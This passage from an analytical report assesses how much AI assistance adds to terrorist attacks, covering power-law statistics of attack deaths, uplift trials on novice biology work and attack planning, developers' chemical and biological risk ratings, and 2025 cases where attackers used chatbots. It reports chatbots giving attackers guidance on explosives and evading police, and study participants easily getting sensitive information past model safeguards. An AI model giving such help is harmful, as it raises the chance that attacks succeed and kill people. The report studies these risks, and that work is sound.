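Other wealthy groups have stayed with conventional weapons. Al-Shabaab in Somalia is al-Qaeda's richest affiliate, according to the Institute for Economics & Peace, and it has its own tax system and intelligence network. Its signature method is a suicide car bomb followed by gunmen. It is unclear from the record whether such a group is unable to make a biological weapon or has no use for one. Klempner's view that ability has been the main limit on mass-casualty attacks fits Aum Shinrikyo better than al-Shabaab, which has been capturing towns with the weapons it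 already has. If a group doesn't want a biological weapon, an AI system that made one easier to build would add little to the risk from that group.

### Why a few attacks cause so many of the deaths

The 20 deadliest attacks of 2025 were 0.7% of all terrorist attacks that year but caused about 23% of the deaths. In 2023, Hamas's 7 October attack on Israel caused 1,150 of the world's 8,654 terrorism deaths, or 13%. When a few very large events account for a large share of the harm, statisticians call the pattern a *heavy tail*.

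Clauset and colleagues found that the sizes of the larger attacks roughly follow a *power law*, meaning that the number of attacks that kill *x* people is proportional to *x*^(−α). The exponent α sets how quickly attacks become rarer as they get larger. A smaller α means a heavier tail, with a larger share of very deadly attacks. To show how strange this pattern is, they imagine American heights following a power law with roughly the real average. One person would be as tall as the Empire State Building and 180 million would be 17 centimetres tall, so the average would be a poor guide to how tall people are.

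For deaths, they estimated α at 2.38. The curve applied only to attacks with at least 12 deaths, which were 547 of the 9,101 fatal attacks in their data. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) estimated α at 2.4 for attacks with at least ten deaths, using data on 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007.

From the exponent one can calculate how much the largest attacks contribute. For attacks more than *k* times the minimum size:

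- **Share of attacks** = *k*^(−(α − 1))
- **Share of deaths** = *k*^(−(α − 2))

The second exponent is closer to zero because a large attack adds one to the number of attacks but hundreds or thousands to the number of deaths. With α = 2.4 and *k* = 100, the share of attacks is 100^(−1.4), or about 0.16%, and the share of deaths is 100^(−0.4), or about 16%. If the minimum is ten deaths, roughly one attack in 630 kills more than 1,000 people, and those attacks cause about a sixth of the deaths.

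Both percentages refer only to attacks that killed ten or more people, which made up about 8% of deadly attacks between 1998 and 2007. If that proportion held for the whole period from 1968, about 1,100 attacks killed ten or more people, and the curve implies that one or two of them killed more than 1,000. The data contain one attack that deadly, the attack on New York on 11 September 2001.

The result is sensitive to α, for which Clauset and Woodard give a margin of error of ±0.1. Attacks that kill more than 1,000 people would account for 25% of deaths if α were 2.3 and 10% if it were 2.5.

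When α is below 2, the curve has no finite average, so the calculation doesn't work. Clauset and colleagues estimated an α of 1.5 for chemical and biological attacks. Taken literally, this would mean that the next very large attack could cause more casualties than all the earlier ones combined, and that the expected harm would depend almost entirely on the largest attack the assessor considered possible. But the estimate is based on only 19 attacks, one of which has a faulty count, and it covers casualties rather than deaths alone. Nearly everyone counted in the Tokyo attack survived, so a curve for deaths could look quite different.

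### How surprising was 11 September?

Clauset and Woodard asked whether the New York attack, with 2,749 deaths in their data, was a freak event. The next largest attack killed about 500 people. They removed the New York attack from the data, drew 10,000 random samples from the remaining attacks, and fitted a curve to each sample. From each curve they calculated the chance of at least one attack that large happening anywhere in the world between 1968 and 2007.

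With a power law, the estimated probability was about 30%, or 35% if the method also chose the minimum size. Two other curves, whose tails eventually fall faster, gave 19% and 11%. There was not enough data to tell which curve was right. The 2007 study had rejected the log-normal curve, which gives 11%, but the 2013 study found it plausible. Even for conventional terrorism, with thousands of recorded attacks, the choice of curve changes the estimate threefold, though none of the curves makes an attack the size of 11 September very unlikely.

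Clauset and Woodard also forecast the chance of another attack at least that large from 2012 to 2021. They put it at 19–46% if there were about 2,000 deadly attacks a year, 4–12% if there were 400, and 64–94% if there were 10,000. No attack of that size happened in that period. This was the more likely outcome in the first two scenarios, so it is only weak evidence about the method.

If large and small attacks belong to the same pattern, as the forecast assumes, anything that increases the number of ordinary attacks also raises the chance of an extraordinary one. A risk assessment that counts only attacks that kill thousands would ignore AI help with bombings that each kill 20 people, even though, on this model, more of those bombings would mean a greater chance of one that kills thousands. But the model assumes that AI would add attacks of all sizes in the usual proportions, and AI might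 add mostly small ones.

There is some historical evidence that the model is stable over time. Clauset and colleagues found that severe attacks came about every seven days from 1977 to 1997 and about every five days from 1998 to 2006, a difference well within the variation from year to year. The general shape of the curve stayed the same after the Cold War ended and many terrorist groups disappeared.

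Paddock (2013), in *Editorial*, introduced the 2013 study and several responses from statisticians, who questioned how best to model rare and extreme events and whether terrorist attacks are independent of one another, as the method assumes. One response, *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014), noted that rare events are difficult to predict from past history alone. Clauset and Woodard accept that their assumption of unchanging conditions is unlikely to hold in the long term, partly because technology changes. The record of past attacks also reflects what police and intelligence services were doing at the time.

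### Whether the record applies to pandemics

The power law gives a poor forecast of attacks that kill 100,000 people, because it was fitted almost entirely to attacks with bombs and guns, the largest of which killed 2,749. If it were extended that far, about one in 400,000 attacks with ten or more deaths would kill at least 100,000 people. With 2,000 deadly attacks a year, that would happen roughly once every 2,400 years.

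A bomb can kill only people who are close to it. With a contagious disease, each infected person may infect others far away, so the number of deaths depends on how easily the disease spreads and how quickly governments respond. Most releases might die out after a few cases and a rare one might grow into a pandemic, with little in between, so a smooth curve would describe the death tolls badly. The Tokyo sarin attack and the anthrax letters are also poor guides to how many people a contagious disease would kill, since sarin is a chemical and anthrax does not spread between people as influenza does.

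Clauset and Woodard hoped that work like theirs would help with estimates of CBRN attacks, but they wrote that researchers lack tested models of how large attacks come about, a particular problem for CBRN. They observed that chemical and biological attacks have been rare at every size, and that this rarity outweighs their heavier tail. That is a fair reading of the past, but people who worry about AI and biological weapons expect such attacks to become less rare.

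Righetti estimated *d* from natural pandemics, which cannot show how often someone would try to start a pandemic deliberately or how often an attempt would succeed. The main evidence on those two terms is that there has been no deliberate pandemic in half a century. By the usual statistical standard, this rules out only yearly chances above about 6%, because even a 6% chance every year would leave about a 5% probability of seeing none in 50 years. The record is therefore compatible with a yearly chance of 6% and with one of 1 in 10,000. At 100,000 deaths per pandemic, the first means 6,000 expected deaths a year, slightly more than all the terrorism deaths of 2025, and the second means ten.

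## What AI assistance adds to chemical and biological attacks

Too few chemical and biological attacks have occurred to show whether AI has made them easier. Researchers therefore study the obstacles that have stopped attackers so far. They ask people to do a harmless version of an attacker's task or to write a plan, then compare those who have AI with those who have only the internet.

### What stands in an attacker's way

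An attacker using a chemical or biological weapon has to choose an approach, obtain materials, produce the agent, deliver it to the victims and avoid detection throughout. AI mostly supplies information, so it helps most with the steps where the attacker lacks information.

| Barrier | What the attacker mostly needs | What AI could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an approach | Information, and the judgment to tell a workable idea from an unworkable one | Finding and comparing published research |
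| Obtaining materials | Money, equipment and suppliers willing to sell | Planning advice, but not the materials |
| Producing the agent | Tacit knowledge and materials | Instructions, and advice when something goes wrong |
| Delivering it | Tacit knowledge and materials, though less of both if a disease spreads by itself | Technical advice |
| Avoiding detection | Information, and discipline over several months | Planning advice |

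Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and can't easily pass on in writing. A beginner following written instructions to throw away unhealthy cells, for example, still has to learn what unhealthy cells look like. Much of the disagreement about AI and biological weapons is over whether a chatbot can teach this kind of skill by answering questions and analyzing photographs.

Chemical and biological attacks face different barriers. A chemical attacker needs more material to harm more people, whereas living organisms used in a biological attack multiply. Delivery matters a great deal for chemicals and for diseases that don't spread between people.

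### Why nuclear and radiological attacks get less attention

The hardest barrier to building a nuclear weapon is getting the material. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* that governments can limit nuclear threats by controlling fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs. Biological threats start from materials that are abundant in nature and require only common laboratory equipment, so skill is one of the main barriers. A chatbot cannot supply fissile material, but it might remove much of the barrier to a biological attack if it taught laboratory skills well.

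Radiological weapons don't fit this explanation as well, because hospitals and factories also use radioactive material. They probably get less attention because one would kill far fewer people than an epidemic could.

Developers' model reports follow the same order of priority. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 has its entries on chemical, radiological and nuclear risks on a single page, and the tests listed after them are biological. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) has sections on biological and chemical weapons but none on nuclear or radiological ones. There is also much less evidence on chemical weapons than on biological ones.

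### A lone attacker who wants to start an epidemic

Righetti models a biological attack by one person or a group of up to five, with $10,000 to $1 million to spend and no direction from a terrorist organisation or a state. They engineer a virus that spreads between people and causes an epidemic, which he defines as more than 10,000 deaths within three years. He chose such attackers partly because they are among the least likely to succeed today, which leaves the most room for AI to change the outcome. His model leaves out state programmes, larger groups such as Aum Shinrikyo, and diseases such as anthrax, so he regards its results as closer to a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI.

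He identifies three barriers that AI might lower:

- **Finding a suitable virus.** This depends on information and scientific judgment. Experts disagree about whether the candidates in published research would cause an epidemic, and even specialists would struggle to discover a new one. Righetti rates the step as hard.
- **Obtaining materials and working unnoticed for months.** This depends on materials and planning. Some companies that sell DNA check what their customers order, and police sometimes discover illegal laboratories. He rates the step as medium.
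- **Building the virus in a laboratory.** This depends on tacit knowledge, which people usually acquire during a doctorate. He rates the step as hard.

The evidence is weakest for the two steps Righetti calls hard. He describes it as limited and finds only moderate agreement among experts, whereas experts largely agree that obtaining materials is of medium difficulty.

Many of the experts he interviewed said that no single barrier would stop every attacker, and that removing one would not guarantee success. Lowering several barriers can raise the risk by more than the sum of their separate effects, as in the hypothetical four-step attack described earlier.

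Righetti also specifies what would count as AI lowering the barriers. For laboratory work, a randomized trial would have to show that AI enabled an additional 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics to build a virus as complex as influenza. For planning, a panel of experts would have to judge AI-assisted attack plans "satisfactory".

In his model, crossing both thresholds raises the share of these graduates who could do the laboratory work from about 1% to 11%. Among people with doctorates in laboratory biology, the share rises from 20% to 40%. But he counts about 20 million of the graduates and only about 150,000 people with such doctorates, so AI would add some 2 million capable people from the first group and 30,000 from the second. How much AI helps beginners is therefore central to this threat model.

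### The trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners with this kind of laboratory work, and reported it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of experience with the main techniques. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and AI.

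The participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used harmless materials. Staff taught everyone laboratory safety and gave them four hours of training in using AI, but did not tell them how to do the tasks or which materials to choose. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The people judging the results did not know which group each sample came from.

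The main measure, which the researchers chose before the trial began, was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate with only the internet, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or raising it to about 2.6 times what it would otherwise be.

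The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 80% and 63%, and this difference was significant. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. But when researchers compare many tasks and subgroups, some differences will look significant by chance.

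Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks after the first into 22 steps and recorded how far each person got. A larger share of the AI group than of the other group completed each step except the final step of assembling DNA. This suggests that AI helped people start the tasks and make progress, even though it didn't help more of them finish.

One reason is that the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with AI first requested materials sooner, but they didn't request the right ones any more often. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show movements that are hard to describe. Over the eight weeks, AI users lowered their estimates of how much AI had helped them, while people without it increasingly believed it would have helped.

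#### The estimate of 1.4 times

Because so few people finished, the researchers also combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model, an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI would make a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They estimated an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all.

This estimate can't simply be multiplied across the steps of an attack. Three steps at 1.42 each would make the whole sequence 2.9 times as likely to succeed, but the same model gave only 1.32 for the three core tasks together, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Multiplying assumes that AI helps equally with every task and that success at one task is unrelated to success at the next. In this trial, AI helped more with some tasks than with others, and a person who is good at one laboratory task is probably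 good at others too.

### What a null result on a rare outcome can show

The trial's main result was null, meaning that it did not detect a difference between the groups. That is weaker than showing that there is no difference, especially when success is rare. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have been ahead by six to five.

Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. In a separate survey, experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Given the internet group's 6.6% success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would raise the success rate to about 12%, so an effect of that size would probably have produced a null result. The trial had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would raise the success rate to about 17%.

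The trial is evidence against very large effects. If AI had raised the share of participants finishing to 40%, the effect would almost certainly have shown up. Righetti's laboratory threshold is an increase of ten percentage points, which would mean about 17% of the AI group finishing. That is at the upper end of the confidence interval, so it is fairly unlikely that these models had crossed the threshold, but the trial does not rule it out. The comparison is also rough because the trial's tasks were simpler than building a virus like influenza.

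Small effects can matter a great deal when many people could attempt an attack. If AI raised the share of science graduates who could build a virus from 1% to 2%, that would mean 200,000 more capable people in Righetti's model. But in a trial with 76 people in each group, researchers would expect about one success without AI and one or two with it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. To detect such a change, they would need thousands of participants or an easier measure, such as how many steps each person completes.

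In other ways, the trial was easier than a real attack would be. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and let participants do the tasks separately, so nobody had to combine them into a complete project. The researchers caution that success in the trial does not show that participants could set up a laboratory and carry out such a project alone. An attacker would also have to avoid detection.

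But the models tested are now more than a year old, and the researchers warn against using their results as a worst case for newer models. Many participants also made limited use of the models, and four in ten of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to one. However, those who used AI more did no better at growing cells, so it is unclear how much extra practice with chatbots would have helped.

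### Ten people at Los Alamos

Romero-Severson and colleagues ran a similar but much smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make harmless bacteria produce a protein related to insulin. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet. On the first attempt, three people with AI and one without succeeded. The paper reports that four of the five with AI and three of the five without had succeeded after two attempts, but its description of the separate attempts adds up to only two successes without AI.

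With five people in a group, neither version is strong evidence of uplift. An expert also briefly guided people who got stuck, which made the groups more alike. The researchers concluded that their task was too easy to reveal much, since beginners could mostly complete it without AI. Hong and colleagues' core sequence was so hard that almost nobody in either group finished it. A trial can measure uplift well only if a moderate number of people succeed without AI, and researchers cannot easily predict that number.

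Romero-Severson and colleagues doubt that trials like these should aim for statistical significance. They argue that people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and that observing where AI helps and where it fails is more useful. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none. Such observations can show developers which barriers remain, but they don't give assessors a number for *p*, the chance that an attempt succeeds.

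### Tests on computers and on paper

AI helps beginners much more when the whole task is on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared beginners with and without AI on eight sets of biology problems relevant to biological weapons. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models often did better alone than the beginners using them, so the beginners were not getting as much help as the models could give. Nearly 90% of participants said they had little difficulty obtaining sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

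*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, contrasts this result with the trial by Hong and colleagues and suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. But the two figures measure different things. Accuracy on a set of problems can quadruple while the chance of completing a weapon barely changes, if the problems cover only a part of the work that was not holding people back.

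Tests of attack planning are also done entirely on paper, and the early ones found little benefit from AI. In a trial by the research organisation RAND with models from the summer of 2023, teams using AI produced plans no more viable than those of teams without it. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, repeated the exercise on a far larger scale. The researchers came from Amazon, which was testing one of its own unreleased models, and from the consultancy Nemesys Insights.

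In one study, researchers asked 527 people with little or no relevant training to write plans for a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear scenario. In the nuclear scenario, participants played a smuggler with $75,000 who wanted to acquire and transfer nuclear material. In the other three, they played a lone attacker with $7,500 who wanted to cause at least 100 casualties. Some participants worked without AI, some used it from the start, and some wrote a plan without it and revised it with AI the next day. Experts then graded the plans without knowing how the participants had written them.

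The researchers defined "material uplift" strictly. AI had to improve at least one score by at least a tenth of the scale, and the improvement had to be statistically significant for both new and revised plans. The table shows the results, with each likelihood given as the lowest of the experts' average estimates for plans written with AI.

| Scenario | Material uplift | AI-assisted plans with expert-level instruction | Estimated chance of delivering the weapon | Estimated chance of mass casualties |
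|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% | 11% |
| Biological | No | 19% | 7% | 2.6% |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% | 21% |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 8% | Not assessed |

The column on expert-level instruction shows that assessments need to measure more than the quality of a chatbot's answers. More than two thirds of the AI-assisted chemical plans included instruction that graders considered as good as an expert's, yet the plans as a whole were not materially better than those written with a search engine. "No" in the table covers a range of results. In the chemical scenario, AI improved the practical side of revised plans by nearly enough to meet the standard. In at least one scenario, AI significantly improved one kind of plan and significantly worsened the other.

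Biology showed the least uplift, which does not fit a simple rule that AI helps on paper but not in the laboratory. Participants in both studies worked without a laboratory, but Zhang's answered separate problems, while Gupta and colleagues' had to produce a complete plan. The studies also used different models. AI may improve the parts of a biological plan without helping a beginner combine them.

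The only uplift that met the standard was in radiological attacks, which developers' tests mostly leave out. This is a reason to test for them more often, though it doesn't show that they are the greater danger. The experts could only estimate whether a planner could obtain radioactive material, and nobody had to obtain any. The study also set its minimum at 100 casualties, far below the threshold of thousands of deaths in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Amazon responded to the result by changing the model's training and content filters, and Gupta and colleagues report that the revised model no longer exceeded their thresholds.

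### What developers conclude about their own models

Anthropic began running its own trials earlier. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one in which two groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring biological weapons. One group used only the internet, and the other also used Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, listed no such trial for the other six developers it examined, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Groups of eight to ten are far too small to measure a modest effect, and the trial again assessed only written plans.

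In spring 2026 Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model. According to *CB Threat Models*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card, no participant in the trial produced a plan that graders considered both greatly improved by the model and credibly executable. The model tended to overcomplicate its designs and could not reliably distinguish workable approaches from unworkable ones. Anthropic still concluded that the model had probably reached CB-1, the company's threshold for helping people with basic training make known weapons. One reason, given in Section 2 of the summary, is that the model can provide "specific, actionable information" that might save even experts considerable time.

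Anthropic has found CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons, harder to judge. In June 2026 it decided that Mythos 5 had not reached the threshold, but the system card, in a copy titled *Claude Fable 5*, calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It adds that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Around the same time, Anthropic said, with some uncertainty, that a smaller model, Sonnet 5, would give only limited help to people who otherwise couldn't make such weapons.

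Most recently, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from the earlier Mythos 5.1 in its tests and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below CB-2. Those weaknesses limit how far it can replace rare human experts. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards as its Fable models.

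Outsiders cannot easily check a developer's conclusion about a model's chemical and biological risk. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that Anthropic's decision depended heavily on evaluations that require a lot of human work. These may be the best evidence about whether a model can replace an expert, but to repeat them, other researchers would need the same specialists and access to the model without its safeguards.

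People with scientific training have also sought such help. The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users* describes a scientist who used Claude in May 2026 for a grant application. The proposed research would have made a virus more transmissible, and Anthropic found signs that it was for a military research body. Anthropic said it could not always tell weapons work from legitimate medical research, and it blocked the activity without waiting to be certain. A trial with undergraduates shows little about how much AI would help such a scientist, who already has the skills, colleagues and equipment that a lone attacker lacks.

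### Precautionary ratings and measured uplift

When Anthropic says it "treats" a model as having reached CB-1, it is partly describing its own decision. It has done this since Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) reports that after testing, the company could not rule out that the model would give dangerous help, so it released the model with stricter safeguards.

OpenAI did the same in biology. In 2025 it warned, in a statement quoted by Righetti, that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. That July it rated its ChatGPT agent "High" in biology and chemistry and applied the safeguards the rating requires. It said this was a precaution, and that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

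A precautionary rating depends on whether a developer can exclude a dangerous amount of uplift, so it can be warranted even when measurements haven't shown that AI makes a difference. In Hong and colleagues' pooled analysis, the interval for the estimated uplift runs from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both 1, meaning that AI makes no difference, and 2, meaning that AI doubles the chance of success. On this evidence, a developer who acts only on proof of uplift would add no safeguards, while one who acts unless it can rule out a doubling would add them.

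The precautionary approach is reasonable when a mistake could kill many people and safeguards are a comparatively small burden. A developer who waited for a trial large enough to settle the question might have released several newer models by then. But an assessor can't tell from a "High" rating how much *p* has risen. A series of such ratings doesn't show that the danger is growing either, since a developer might give them because its models have improved or because its older tests have become too easy to rule anything out.

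Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Opus 4 in 2025, mainly out of concern about people with basic training. In September 2026, according to The Indian Express, the company said that the model had not been capable enough to give skilled users meaningful help with dangerous biological research. This is consistent with the earlier decision, but it shows that stricter safeguards aren't proof that a model is already useful to weapons scientists.

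## What AI assistance adds to shootings, stabbings and bombings

Conventional attacks have fewer technical barriers for AI to lower than chemical and biological ones. A stabbing, for example, requires no laboratory, rare materials or scientific training. But far more people attempt conventional attacks, so even a small rise in *p*, the chance that an attempt succeeds, could lead to many more deaths. The evidence on AI's effect comes from investigations of attackers who used it and from tests of what chatbots will tell a would-be attacker.

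### The barriers to a conventional attack

Nearly every adult can get a knife, but almost none attack anyone with one. Stabbings are rare mainly because few people are willing to kill. An AI system that only made people more capable would therefore add few stabbings. Shootings also depend on access to guns. An American adult can usually buy a rifle legally, while a Japanese teenager has almost no chance of getting one. A chatbot can explain the law to either but can't supply the gun. A bombing takes materials, somewhere to work and technical knowledge, and a beginner's device may fail or injure the person making it.

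Klempner thinks ability matters more than motive in mass-casualty attacks, but motive probably matters more in stabbings, and in shootings where guns are easy to buy.

AI could still help with much of the preparation. An attacker has to choose a place and a time, and chatbots can quickly find and combine the relevant facts, most of which are public. They can also draw up budgets and schedules, which matter much more to a team that has to travel and arrive together than to one man with a knife. A better plan could raise both *p* and *d*, the number of deaths if the attack succeeds.

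Translation helps groups reach people who don't share their language. Wells (2025) notes in *Mapping Terrorist AI Use* that researchers expected translation to improve recruitment, but he found little evidence that extremists were reaching new audiences more effectively. Free translation software also predates chatbots, which limits what chatbots add.

Among these attacks, technical problems arise mostly with bombs. A chatbot can respond to a person's own account of what has gone wrong, whereas a search engine only returns existing pages. As with laboratory work, the question is whether a conversation can replace practical experience. If it can, AI would change bombings more than other conventional attacks.

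In the data of Clauset and colleagues, bombings also killed or injured about eight times as many people on average as knife attacks. Someone who switched from a knife to a bomb on a chatbot's advice might therefore do much more harm, or fail completely. If a knife attack succeeded 80% of the time, a bombing would need to succeed about 10% of the time to cause as many casualties. A beginner would probably need a success rate above 10%, because experienced groups carried out many of the bombings behind that average.

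A chatbot might also affect motivation. People who plan violence often lose interest or change their minds over the weeks of preparation, and a chatbot that agrees with them at any hour could keep some of them going. Jonathan Hall, who reviews terrorism law for the British government, fears that terrorists will build chatbots to draw users into extremism, so that people radicalise themselves without meeting a recruiter, according to an article from GNET, a research network on extremism and technology. That would raise *A*, the number of people who attempt violence.

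### What attackers in 2025 used AI for

Published accounts describe at least six attacks or attempts in the first half of 2025. The Algemeiner's *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created ‘New Era of Terrorism,’ Study Reveals* (2025) summarises a report by Steven Stalinsky, of the Middle East Media Research Institute, on three of them, in New Orleans, in Las Vegas and at a police station in Israel. Wells covers Las Vegas, a school in Pirkkala, Finland, and the New York subway. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* adds details on Las Vegas and Pirkkala. An article posted by the House Homeland Security Committee covers the shooting at Florida State University.

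| Attack | What the attacker reportedly used AI for | Basis for the claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Orleans, January | Wore AI-enabled smart glasses while preparing and carrying out the attack | Stalinsky's report | 14 people killed |
| Las Vegas, January | Guidance on explosives and on evading police | Logs from the investigation | Attacker shot himself before his device exploded; nobody else died |
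| Police station in Israel, March | Consulted ChatGPT beforehand | Stalinsky's report | Teenager tried to stab an officer |
| Florida State University, April | Discussed plans for an attack with ChatGPT | Allegation about the suspect | Two people killed |
| Pirkkala, May | Writing a manifesto and preparing the attack | Analysis of the case for GNET | Three pupils stabbed |
| New York subway, June | Help with making an explosive device | The suspect's own statement | Device thrown onto the tracks |

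Chat logs are stronger evidence of AI assistance than a suspect's statement that he "used AI", because they record what he asked and what the chatbot answered. The suspect may also have reasons to exaggerate or shift the blame.

The Las Vegas logs are good evidence that the attacker used ChatGPT, but not of what he would have done without it. He was a serving US Army special forces soldier, so he had more relevant training than most people who might ask a chatbot about explosives. ChatGPT probably helped him less than it would have helped a beginner.

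In Pirkkala, a 16-year-old spent months refining a manifesto and a plan with a chatbot before he stabbed three girls at his school. A manifesto doesn't make a knife attack more likely to succeed. If the chatbot made a difference, it may have done so by keeping him thinking about the attack, but a diary or an online forum might have had the same effect.

Less is known about the Florida State University shooting. The suspect "discussed plans" with ChatGPT, which could mean that he got tactical advice or that he described his state of mind and the program did little to help him. The first would be relevant to *p* and the second to *A*. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has widened an investigation of OpenAI since the shooting, and it may show which happened.

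The New Orleans attack shows how easily a death toll can become associated with AI. The attacker killed 14 people by driving a truck into a crowd. Stalinsky's description doesn't say which functions of the smart glasses the attacker used, and a person can film a street with the glasses without using any AI feature. The deaths are therefore very weak evidence about AI's contribution.

AI's role is least clear in the deadliest of these six cases. In the two cases where attackers reportedly got technical help with explosives, the only person who died was the Las Vegas attacker, who shot himself. Six cases are far too few to establish a pattern, but they show why an assessor should not treat the total deaths as harm done by AI.

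### Islamic State and other organised groups

Organised groups have used generative AI mainly for propaganda. Islamic State's branch in Afghanistan and the surrounding region produced AI-generated news bulletins in March and May 2024 to claim responsibility for major attacks, but such bulletins did not become a regular method. Wells found that most other AI-generated Islamic State material came from supporters rather than the group's official accounts, and that al-Qaeda had produced only isolated examples.

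Far-right extremists in Europe used AI-generated images and videos more widely, but an analysis that Wells cites found that such content made up only about 2% of posts on X by a range of British far-right groups and personalities between January and May 2025. Such propaganda could lead more people to attempt violence, but an assessor can learn very little from it about whether their attempts would succeed.

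To explain why terrorists have been slow to adopt generative AI, Wells compares them with organised criminals, who took it up much faster and profit from it through fraud, fake identity documents and sexual abuse images. Many of the tools are free and easy to use, so a lack of money or skill doesn't explain the difference well. Ideology may explain some of it, since criminals are usually more pragmatic. Wells also suggests that groups in the countries with the most terrorism may find that their present methods work well enough. That would fit Boko Haram in Nigeria, which has rifles, fighters and territory and doesn't depend on a chatbot to carry out raids.

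If Wells is right, AI currently matters more to isolated attackers in peaceful countries than to the groups that kill most of terrorism's victims. A chatbot can give an isolated attacker advice that he has nobody else to ask for.

### More than 30 cases and more than 70 deaths

Tech Against Terrorism's count of more than 30 cases and more than 70 deaths shows that attackers use AI systems. The attacks might have happened anyway with the same result, so the count doesn't show that AI caused any of the deaths.

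Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that AI raises an attacker's chance of success from 10% to 12%. Of every 12 successful attacks by people who used AI, ten would have succeeded without it, and AI would account for two. At that rate, about 12 of 70 deaths would be due to AI. If AI raised the chance from 10% to 20%, half of the deaths would be due to it, and if it made no difference, none would be. The count of 70 deaths is compatible with all three cases.

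The count could also be too low, because police don't always publish what they find on a suspect's devices and some attackers delete their chats. As investigators learn to check for chatbot use, the number of known cases will rise even if attackers' behaviour stays the same.

The number of attackers who have used a chatbot will also rise simply because more people use chatbots. Imran Ahmed, who heads the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), says in a text reproduced by MEXC that 64% of Americans aged 13 to 17 have used a chatbot and 28% use one daily. If teenage attackers resemble other teenagers, about two thirds of them would have used a chatbot even if chatbots were useless for violence. Most of that use would be for homework and conversation, so a count has to separate attackers who merely had an account from those who asked for help with an attack.

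### Whether AI has given attackers anything new

In September 2025 Wells reviewed the public cases, including Las Vegas, Pirkkala and the New York subway, and concluded that AI did not appear to have provided a capability or technique in any of them that would have been hard to get otherwise. He added that at least two of those three might not count as terrorism. He predicted that AI would appear more often in terrorism investigations as chatbots replaced ordinary search, and warned against mistaking this for a change in what terrorists could do.

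Three months later, Broekaert and Webber (2025), in *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*, reported a notable rise in such cases. They had built a database of plots and attacks from that year in which AI was used for operational planning. Plotters used AI to learn about subjects such as explosives and avoiding detection, to create images of their planned attacks, and to refine their tactics with personalised, step-by-step advice.

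Wells predicted the rise in numbers, so it doesn't count against his conclusion. Most of these uses also have older equivalents. Broekaert and Webber point out that terrorists have long relied on forums, social media and messaging apps for operational knowledge. Personalised advice is the most interesting of the three because a search engine can't provide it, but members of Islamic State did so in the 2010s, when they coached attackers in other countries through messaging apps.

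A chatbot could have one important advantage over a human coach. To get a coach, a plotter had to contact a terrorist group, and police and intelligence services watch for such contact. Asking a chatbot avoids that risk, although it leaves a record with the company that runs the chatbot. None of the published accounts shows that an attack succeeded because the plotter avoided such contact, but this is a plausible way for AI to help someone who gains no new technical knowledge from it.

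Cases from 2026 haven't settled the question either. After the February shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, a victim's family alleged in a lawsuit that ChatGPT had given the attacker guidance, but the allegation doesn't show that the attacker couldn't have found the same guidance elsewhere. Wells's conclusion still holds, based on the public record.

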